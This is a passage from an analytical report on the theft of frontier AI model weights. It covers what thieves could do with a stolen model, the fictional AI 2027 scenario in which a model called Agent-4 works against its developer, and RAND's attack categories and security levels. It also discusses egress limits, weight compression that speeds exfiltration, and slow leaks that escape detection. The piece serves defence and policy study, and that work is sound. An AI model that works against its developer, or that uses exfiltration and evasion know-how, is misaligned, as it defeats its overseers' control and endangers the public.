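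### What each type of thief could do in the first year

No known theft of a research-capable model exists to compare with, so what follows is inference from the figures above.

A criminal group with 100 accelerators could run between a few hundred and a few thousand copies of the model, enough for a great deal of hacking and fraud, and no provider could cut the group off. It could cheaply remove the model's refusals and take on small research projects. It could not build a successor, because repeating the three-month training run in the earlier example would take it 250 years. Its largest effect on AI research would probably come from selling or publishing the weights, because whoever obtained them might have far more chips.

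An AI company would get more out of the model than anyone else with the same number of chips, because it already has the engineers, data and software. Many AI companies also have the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists second- and third-tier developers of language models among the likely users of the world's remaining AI computing power. With 10,000 accelerators, such a company could have tens of thousands of copies working on its own code and experiments within the year. It could also distil the stolen model without needing fake accounts, using the full reasoning that Anthropic hides from customers. If it had enough computing power for training, it might have its own model close to the stolen one in ability by the end of the year. The need for secrecy would slow the company down, because anyone who worked with the copy could expose the theft.

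A mid-sized state might have the same 10,000 accelerators in a national computing centre but few people who have trained a leading model. Its intelligence service could use the copies for hacking, translation and analysis almost immediately, because the model would need no further training for these jobs. AI research would go more slowly than at the company, at least until the state had hired or trained the staff. The state might share the weights with a domestic AI company to speed up the research, but giving more people access would make the weights easier to steal again.

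A leading state could give the model to its best AI companies and pool their chips, though export controls might limit its supply. With several hundred thousand accelerators, it could run millions of copies on ordinary agent tasks, or run fewer copies and use the remaining accelerators for experiments and training. It could also start training a successor, but a large run takes three months or more, so it could finish only about four in a row in the first year.

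Even the optimistic model implies only a modest head start in that time. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the efficiency of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After 12 months, efficiency would have risen about 13-fold, compared with about 6-fold at a constant pace. The calculation favours the thief by assuming full automation, no shortage of computing and a starting pace equal to that of the leading developers. But it may also be too cautious, because it leaves out the sudden jump in research labour when millions of copies start work. If that jump mattered more than the shortage of chips, a leading state could move much faster than these figures suggest. It is the only thief on this list with enough computing to test this within a year.

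## Whether a theft would end the period of controlled use

The developer can keep working with its own copy after a theft, so whether the period of controlled use has ended depends on what one expects it to provide, which could be exclusive control, lead time, or safe use. Exclusive control means that only the developer can run the model. Lead time is how long the developer could stop making its models more capable before a less careful rival caught up. Safe use means that nobody runs a model this capable in a way that risks a catastrophe.

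Exclusive control ends as soon as a thief has a complete copy of the weights. A copy that was never used would do little harm, so the reason to worry about theft is its effect on lead time and safe use.

A thief could end safe use within days by hacking or doing weapons research with the stolen copy. Such direct misuse does not change the developer's lead, and alignment research can continue unless the damage is bad enough to disrupt it.

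A thief could also use the copy to train stronger models without taking precautions. This takes longer and needs far more chips. As long as the developer stays ahead, its own models will be the first to become hard to control, and it can stop there to work on alignment. If the thief is G months behind and advances at a fraction v of the developer's usual pace, it catches up G ÷ v months after the developer stops. For example, a thief two months behind and half as fast would need four months. A theft makes G smaller, and it also makes v larger if the stolen model is good at research.

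Finally, the developer might drop its own precautions because it thinks it has lost its lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that America would lose any lead if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, the theft he feared most. Both countries would then race, because even a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could give one of them a decisive military advantage. Even if America still finished slightly ahead, as some people expect, he thinks a lead of one to two months would leave no margin for safety, whereas one to two years would leave a reasonable one.

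The developer might drop its precautions just because it believes the thief could catch up, even if the thief does nothing careless. But the developer and its government could also choose to keep those precautions.

### Whether thieves are less careful

Ladish supports premise 2 with what he calls a selection effect, meaning that people willing to steal a model are probably less cautious than most. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he gives the example of OpenAI's plan at the time, which relied on AI systems of roughly human ability to do alignment research. A thief in a hurry could have the same systems work on making AI more capable or on gaining a strategic advantage.

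The strength of this effect depends on how much more willing careless groups are to steal than careful ones are. Suppose half of the groups able to steal a model are careless. If they are three times as likely to try as the careful ones, three quarters of the thieves will be careless, compared with half if both are equally likely to try.

Stealing a model is a serious crime for companies and individuals, so those that do it are probably more reckless than most. Theft is a weaker sign of recklessness in states because they spy routinely. Ladish's examples include China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter and of 22 million American personnel records. A country that copies a fighter jet may still test its own version carefully.

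A government also has reason to be careful, because it could lose power to an AI it did not control. It would therefore probably want safeguards against a model with its own goals. This motive would not stop the government from misusing the model deliberately, for example in cyberattacks on its enemies. A state that is behind may accept risks it would refuse if it were ahead, and officials who have never trained such a model may miss the warning signs. Secrecy makes mistakes more likely, because the state cannot easily ask outside experts to check its work.

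Some of the developer's alignment work could help the thief too. The thief can use any methods the developer has published, and how much they help depends on how much they slow its research or weaken its model. A thief that wanted to keep control of its AI would readily adopt a method that took a week and left the model just as capable, but it would be tempted to skip one that halved the pace of its research.

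Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that the developer's progress in alignment makes no difference. A thief could still be careless, but published methods that take few resources to apply would make a thief who wanted to be careful much less dangerous. The more of these methods the developer had found before the theft, the less harm the theft would do.

Another hope is that a well-aligned model would stay aligned after being stolen. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, says that accepting human oversight does not mean obeying anyone who has gained control of Claude's weights. A stolen Claude might therefore refuse to work for a thief, but only if it noticed the theft. The thief would control everything the copy reads, and most research tasks would look the same as they did at Anthropic.

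If the copy did refuse, the thief could cheaply retrain it. This might remove the refusals but leave other good traits, such as the absence of hidden goals. Those traits would protect the thief as well as everyone else, but they might not survive heavy further training for research. Good alignment is therefore useful protection in the early days after a theft, but a weak defence against a thief with time and skilled staff.

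### How much sooner the end would come

A theft, even by a careless thief, can end the period of controlled use only if that period would otherwise have continued. Open-weight models limit how long it can last, because anyone can download them and run them without safeguards. Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November.

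Models that anyone can download are about four months behind the best models. If this lag holds, a theft today would make uncontrolled use of a model as good as today's best possible about four months sooner than it would otherwise be.

Epoch AI measures how long open-weight models take to match a model after its release, so a theft shortens controlled use by more if the developer first keeps the model to itself. Suppose the developer holds a new model back for H months, open-weight models match it L months after its release, and the theft happens S months after the developer first has it. The theft then brings uncontrolled use forward by H + L − S months, or not at all if that number is negative.

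| Situation | H | L | S | Months brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model released and stolen at once | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Model released at once, stolen three months later | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model held back for six months, stolen at once | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Model held back for six months, stolen at once, with twice the lag | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |

The six months are only an illustration, but developers do hold back their best research models. Unreleased models produced the speed-up at Anthropic. A company that never released such a model could stay ahead of open-weight developers for much longer than four months.

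The lag is also uncertain and may be growing. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of half-built furniture. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If that were true of Epoch AI's index as well, the lag would be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may be measurement error, because the outside companies that host open-weight models for such tests sometimes run them badly.

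Moreover, these estimates measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one, while the effect of a theft depends on how long open models will take to match today's best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. If closed models have just made a large jump, open ones may need much longer than the usual lag to catch up.

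Some evidence from later in the summer points towards a smaller gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, though this doesn't show that they match Anthropic's unreleased models at research.

The argument also depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models. Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an online service. If other companies also kept their weights private, or governments made them do so, a theft could shorten the period of controlled use by far more than four months.

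Losing even four months could be serious. If models were both capable enough for alignment research and still safe to use for only a year, four months would be a third of that time. The last months might also be the most valuable, because the models would be most capable then.

As of late 2026, the theft of a model already on sale would probably shorten the period of controlled use by a few months, while the theft of an unreleased research model could shorten it by most of a year. On Epoch AI's figures, the mostly Chinese developers of open-weight models were only months behind American companies. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and his fear of losing a lead of one to two years fits that lag poorly.

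### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how these effects could combine in a detailed fictional theft. It describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. China's leaders think they may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company would notice and improve its security, so they must decide whether to wait for a better model. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

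An AI monitor spots the transfer. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent has retrained the stolen model and is using it. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but advances half as fast, mainly because it lacks computing power.

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. Others object that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could let China take the lead.

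*AI 2027* has two endings, which split when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. China's leader later offers large concessions in return for a pause, partly because Chinese researchers have convinced him that AI may be misaligned and partly because he fears that American AI could topple his government. The Americans refuse because they are winning, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

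In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a more transparent model that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The American government has given OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors, so OpenBrain still has five times as much as DeepCent.

The stolen copy doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. It shrinks OpenBrain's lead, which gives people there a reason not to stop, but an American committee makes the fatal decision to continue, and it would have decided otherwise if two of its ten members had changed their votes. The slowdown ending also shows why a thief might not use safer methods even if it knew them. Using them would require a company in a close race to give up more than two thirds of its research speed-up.

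Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the theft succeeds, that Agent-2 triples the pace of research, that the retaliation fails and that a two-month gap sways the committee. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare the scenario, but consider everything after 2026 much less well grounded than the earlier part.

AI 2027 does not describe what would have happened without the theft. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind, so the company would have felt some pressure to hurry anyway. If DeepCent had also stayed six months behind, the theft shortened OpenBrain's lead by four months. The loss was probably larger, because Agent-2 would have helped OpenBrain pull away. By September OpenBrain is making about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. At that pace a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, so measuring the lag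 in months can greatly understate what a theft gives away.

### Six kinds of theft

If a criminal group with almost no computing power stole the weights, the developer would lose exclusive control but keep most of its lead. The group could use the model on rented chips for fraud and hacking, which could do great harm without stopping anyone's alignment research. If the group sold the weights, the outcome would depend on the buyer.

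A state whose own models were three months behind the developer's would gain at least three months from a theft, and more if it stole an unreleased model. The developer would have no lead left, so any pause would let the state move ahead. The gap might reopen, because it is easier to repeat what a leader has shown to work than to find the next step. If the state advanced at half the developer's pace, it would be three months behind again after six months. A theft by a state this close behind is the most likely to make a developer abandon its precautions, because the state would be close enough to win.

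The theft of a superseded model could still matter a great deal if the model can do research that the thief's own models cannot. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a better model only a month after Agent-2 is stolen, yet the stolen copy still speeds up DeepCent's research. The theft would change nothing if an equally good open-weight model were already available.

A theft that nobody noticed for a year would be less likely to start a race, because the developer would have no reason to panic. But the developer would plan its pauses around a lead it no longer had, and nobody would be looking for the copy. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, they would probably have overtaken the stolen model by the end of the year, so the lasting damage would come from whatever the thief had built with it. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said in February 2024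 that he expected such thefts had already happened. If he was right, they had no visible effect, but the models of that time could do little research.

A public leak of an unreleased research model would end both exclusive control and safe use almost at once. If 100 groups could run the model and each independently had a 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one was careless would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The developer would also lose its lead over every group with enough chips. But open-weight developers would have had the same effect later, so the time lost is again at most H + L − S.

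An allied government would be the least worrying thief. It would have little reason to race against the developer's country, and once the theft was discovered, the two governments could agree on safeguards. The developer would lose exclusive control, but the main threat to its lead and to safe use would be a second theft, because there would be two copies to protect. If each copy independently had a 10% chance of being stolen by a hostile actor in a given year, the chance of at least one being stolen that year would be 19%.

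## What the five security levels mean

The fourth premise is that attackers can overcome the security around the weights in time. A leading state has a much better chance than a criminal group against the same defences, so judging the premise requires a way to match attackers with defences. The usual one comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) that sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL3 means security that can probably stop an OC3 attack, and the other levels are defined the same way.

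### The five operational capacities

RAND (2024) defines each capacity by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Capacity | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
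| OC4 | Leading states and their hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The same intelligence agency can appear in two rows. The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. So the security a developer needs depends on both how skilled a state is and how badly it wants the weights.

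The budgets understate what states can do, because a state that has already built its hacking tools and tapped the relevant cables can reuse them at little extra cost. An OC5 team also draws on access its government has built up over decades and on expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An operation costing $100 million would fall between OC4 and OC5, so a developer at SL4 could not count on stopping it.

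OC3 is an odd category because it combines insiders with criminal syndicates. An employee with access to the weights does not need ten colleagues or a million dollars to steal them. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap.

### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
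|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the developer has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a weakness in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, poorly protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with a machine-learning tool that the developer uses |
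| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communication line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising equipment before the supplier delivers it |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these techniques have been used in practice. A breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption devices, and weakened its products. RAND lists a few other techniques, mainly AI-specific ones, because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were likely to work soon. It also includes distillation because its study covers imitating a model as well as stealing its weights.

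A developer is only as secure as its weakest category, because an attacker needs only one route that works. Excellent network security does not make up for an employee who takes bribes or a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server.

### How RAND estimated feasibility

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 staff of leading AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops to debate the scores in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

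A score describes the chance that a single operation could carry out the technique against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The technique succeeds if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it reflects the most capable attackers within each capacity.

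Feasibility varies widely between attack vectors. Amateurs can send fraudulent emails to thousands of people, and criminals sell a service for $400 a month that gets past common two-step logins. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker could buy one of the cheapest with its whole budget, while an OC3 group could afford several. Breaking the basic encryption behind an access system is so hard that RAND expects only a few states to manage it.

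Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only developers that want to stop states need to defend against them. (The report's summary puts the number that only states can use at about a dozen.)

RAND also used the scores to help assign defences to levels. A defence first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. For example, if a technique scored 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 across the five capacities, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because some measures only work in combination.

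These scores cannot be turned into the probability that someone will steal a particular model. They assume a weakly protected victim, but a leading AI developer has better defences. A theft also usually takes several techniques in a row. The scores cover only one attempt, and if ten groups tried independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%.

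### What each level requires

A developer can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and ordinary good practice, such as requiring multifactor logins and giving employees only the access they need. SL1 stops few attackers other than amateurs. At SL2, the developer applies the industry's best practice everywhere. It keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them whenever they move, logs sensitive actions and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

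**SL3** has to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. The developer moves the weights to dedicated machines and cuts the number of people with access. Those people work through software designed to let them use the model without copying the weights. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. People and programs monitor for unusual behaviour, and decoys inside the network help expose intruders.

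Developers at this level must assume that an attacker already has access they don't know about, so they need two independent layers of security in case one fails. They also hire an elite outside team, show it the system's design and code, and have it attack as an outsider or insider might.

**SL4** has to stop the standard operations of leading states, which may hold many zero-days. Chinese law, for example, requires people who discover such flaws to report them to the government before telling the software's maker. A second layer of software may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can probably get through both layers. SL4 therefore calls for four independent layers and moves the most critical protections from software into hardware.

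One measure is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, so someone who has taken over the rest of the machine should be unable to read them. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The developer tests employees' integrity from time to time and vets its investors. Its security team must be able to find zero-days itself and have the authority to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security.

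**SL5** has to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except when serving customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and even approved staff cannot carry large amounts of data out of it. The developer uses mathematical proof to check key hardware designs, and makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It also protects executives and other people who handle sensitive material. Security takes priority over uptime, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

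SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing against a given attacker, all of them would fail 25% of the time at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a bribed administrator or a flaw in a shared component could defeat several at once.

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is weaker than the other four. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers matched to that level, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its matching attackers.

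In 2024 nobody could build an SL5 system. Nevo and colleagues thought the critical measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, or until 2029 if work had begun at once. They doubted that companies would do this without being asked, and expected full SL5 to need help from the national security community. One missing component was a sealed device that could hold the weights and run the model without releasing them.

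Governments can investigate job applicants more thoroughly than companies can. They also have secret intelligence on how other states attack, which companies lack, and they can pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

### Work on SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together engineers, company security chiefs and former officials. It wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

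The draft is written mainly for an AI developer close to fully automated AI research. The developer's entire research network would have no outside connection. Within it, sealed sections called weight enclaves would hold the most sensitive models. Only cryptographically signed code that had passed testing could run in these enclaves, and nobody could write code interactively there. AI agents could still write and run experiments, but on confined machines elsewhere in the network. The design is meant to keep automated research going while moving most of its activity away from the weights.

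Each enclave would occupy a single facility built to American standards for handling secret intelligence, with shielding to keep stray radio signals from revealing data. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The draft sets out five tiers of clearance, and the top two require interviews with the employee and people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company can come to government clearance, but leave open whether it is close enough.

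Chips are another obstacle. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protection for data in memory depends partly on the computer's main processor, so the chip is not secure by itself. Commercial chip makers also do not design for an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. New protections take years to develop, so an AI developer has to negotiate them with the manufacturer long before it needs them.

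Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies could not simply copy government practice, because many of their engineers are not American citizens and official clearances take too long. She added that splitting research into tightly closed compartments would slow it prohibitively, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She recommended making the systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives attackers another way in. She also wanted developers to treat their own AI models as possible insiders. The 2026 draft accepts this danger but leaves measures specific to it for a later version.

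Thiergart did not know whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is partly encouraging. It describes a design for running finished models, with links that carry data in only one direction, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build it today. But the software would be fixed, and connectivity and physical access would be restricted, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would suit research badly, because researchers keep changing the model and the code around it.

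The security level of a model's weights does not cover the methods used to build them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a necessary base for protecting those methods. They say a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a wider agenda, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no developer can supply by itself. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof device for weights eighth. RAND had recommended both in 2024 and had called confidential computing feasible in the near term, but both still needed work in 2026.

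The timing of SL5 matters for premise 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research unless efforts change. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If a developer waited until that month to activate SL5, it might not finish until September, even with all the buildings, chips and staff ready. If these were not ready, the developer could be exposed for years.

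### How far the scale can be trusted

The scale rests on expert judgement, which is least certain at the levels that matter most for theft by states. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could even seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued over whether a developer had to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people, and whether limits on outgoing data were worth having.

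Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a few people may have determined some of the scores. Known attacks cannot settle these disagreements, because the most capable attackers are also the best at hiding. RAND concludes that its estimates may well be too low. However, people who work in security may be inclined to overestimate threats, which would bias the estimates upward.

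The later work is not independent confirmation, because many of the same people wrote it. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, was also a senior author of the RAND study on methods and of the July 2026 agenda. Dan Lahav, his co-author in 2024, also worked on the agenda. Lahav is the chief executive of Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations, and say that RAND told the outside reviewers about the conflict before they read the paper.

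No test certifies that a developer has reached a level. RAND did not intend the levels as a standard, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the lists of measures as preliminary systems that "roughly" achieve each one. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still have a badly configured server that lets a thief in. Two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things. The July 2026 agenda calls for agreed ways to audit AI companies and for common rules on realistic test attacks, which suggests that neither existed in adequate form by then. Until they do, a claimed level is better evidence of which measures a company has adopted than of which attackers it can stop.

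A level can also mean either the attack a developer should be able to stop or the list of measures for stopping it. RAND defines SL3 as stopping an OC3 attack, but the list of measures dates from 2024. If attackers improve and the list stays the same, a developer that follows every item will no longer meet the definition. AI could make this more likely, because OC3 is defined by what ten people can do with a million dollars. If AI tools let those ten do the work of a hundred, a criminal syndicate could mount an attack close to OC4, and defences built against earlier syndicates might fail. Thiergart gave an early example in May 2025, when someone had just used an OpenAI model to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Defenders can use the same tools, so the levels may need to be revised more often, though not always made stricter.

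The most serious objection is that no system people use every day can keep out a leading state. RAND partly agreed in 2024, saying that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected model against such an attacker. Taking the model offline removes the easiest routes of attack but leaves others, because staff still have to go in and out, suppliers deliver chips, and researchers need new data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area and checking it for hidden attacks, but acknowledge that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Companies under commercial pressure might also adopt weaker measures and call them SL5.

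This objection is strongest against models sold to millions of customers. An unreleased research model is easier to isolate because only the developer's own staff and agents need it. Its theft would also shorten the period of controlled use the most. Security does not have to last forever to protect that period. If it delays a theft by a year, the developer gains a year of alignment work, and Thiergart thought that even late and imperfect measures could make attacks far more expensive. The gain will be smaller if the state prepares early. An OC5 operation can take years, but a state can recruit employees and compromise suppliers before the target model exists.

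## Limits on outgoing data and other defences, and what they cost research

Several of the defences designed for model weights rely on the file's size. A password or a page of research notes can leave a network in a fraction of a second, but a file of several terabytes needs either hours on a fast connection or a disk that someone carries out of the building. Developers can slow the connection, keep the file on few machines, and restrict which people and programs can access it.

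### How long a theft would take

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network in a given time. It sets the time that a thief needs to copy the weights over the network:

days needed = file size ÷ permitted outgoing rate

A 10-terabyte file takes under 3 hours at 1 gigabyte per second and about 116 days at 1 megabyte per second. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections after China steals Agent-2, so that copying the next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months.

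A slow transfer gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the chance of detection is the same every day, then:

chance of going unnoticed = (1 − daily detection chance)^days

If the developer has a 1% chance of detecting the 116-day transfer each day, the whole transfer goes unnoticed 31% of the time. With a 5% daily chance, that falls to about 0.3%. A developer that notices on day 100 can still cut the connection, leaving the thief with an incomplete file that is probably worth far less than the complete one.

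However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than earlier work had assumed. A file 16 times smaller would take about 7 days to send out instead of 116.

| Daily detection chance | Unnoticed for 116 days | Unnoticed for 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 93% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 70% |

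Brown and colleagues use the lowest of these detection rates in their model because they expect attackers to keep their activity low. The formula may also overstate how likely the defender is to detect a theft. It treats each day as an independent chance of detection, but monitors that cannot recognise a transfer on the first day may well still miss it on the hundredth.

The compression result has limits too. The 16-fold saving assumes a file with two bytes per weight. If the developer already uses one byte, the saving would be about eightfold and the transfer would take two weeks. The result also comes from a very small model, and a somewhat larger one lost much more of its ability in a similar test. However, some leading models may be smaller than 10 terabytes before compression. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives the size of frontier weights as hundreds of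 gigabytes or more. At 1 megabyte per second, 500 gigabytes would take under six days to transfer without compression.

Slowing a theft can make it pointless. If open-weight models match a newly released model after four months, a thief who needs 116 days to copy it gains almost nothing. But if the developer keeps the model to itself for six months before release, the same theft still brings uncontrolled use forward by about six months.

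### What the limit has to let through

The developer could offset 16-fold compression by lowering the limit 16-fold, to about 63 kilobytes per second, but the data from its own work would have to fit through the same connection. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second without pause, at 4 bytes per token, they would produce about 6 megabytes of text a second, which is too much even for the limit of 1 megabyte per second.

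Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written in 2024 for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes compressing the strong model's output as a remedy. A weaker model, which the developer would not mind losing, runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts what the strong model will write, so only the corrections have to cross. In a small test, the corrections took less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the 30,000 agents would need about 190 kilobytes per second, which is under the 1-megabyte limit but over the 63-kilobyte one.

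Much of the model's text also does not need to be sent out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or having the strong model write only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out.

Greenblatt also hoped for a stronger guarantee. If a model's total output over its lifetime took up less space than its weights, the developer could cap outgoing data at that total, and even a very patient thief could not get the weights out over the network. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up 10 terabytes. At one bit per token, they would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

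He gave a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply rule out all but physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would be useful without that guarantee. He said he was not a security expert. His estimates predate the compression result, which would shrink the 100 terabytes to about 6, though he expected that attackers could use only a small part of the outgoing traffic.

Developers can also check that outgoing answers come from the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a separate, isolated server that reruns the model and tests whether it would have produced each answer. With this check on a model with 30 billion weights, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without detection. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. But the checking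 server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also guard.

A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), lets the developer run this test after every answer while keeping the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level. A server has to send out some data to answer users, and the paper found that some very slow attacks escaped detection for 250 answers. Leaking data that slowly could make stealing a large file impractical, but it is fast enough to steal a small secret such as a password.

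None of this stops an intruder from using the model where it is. Redwood Research acknowledges this danger in its proposal but considers it much less bad than losing the weights.

### Controlling people, programs and machines

A limit on outgoing data does not stop an employee who carries the weights out on a disk. Guards can search people as they leave, and a rule that staff work in pairs makes it harder to copy anything unseen. Greenblatt suggested a data centre with a single entrance, which staff could enter only in groups of five who watched one another. Such measures make theft by one person much harder, but they may fail if several people cooperate or if the thief is in charge of the guards.

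Keeping few copies of the weights in few places leaves less to guard. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid network links between weight enclaves. If the developer needed the weights at a second site, staff would have to carry them there on encrypted disks. Attackers would then have no forgotten copies or long-distance connections to target, but they could target the disks in transit.

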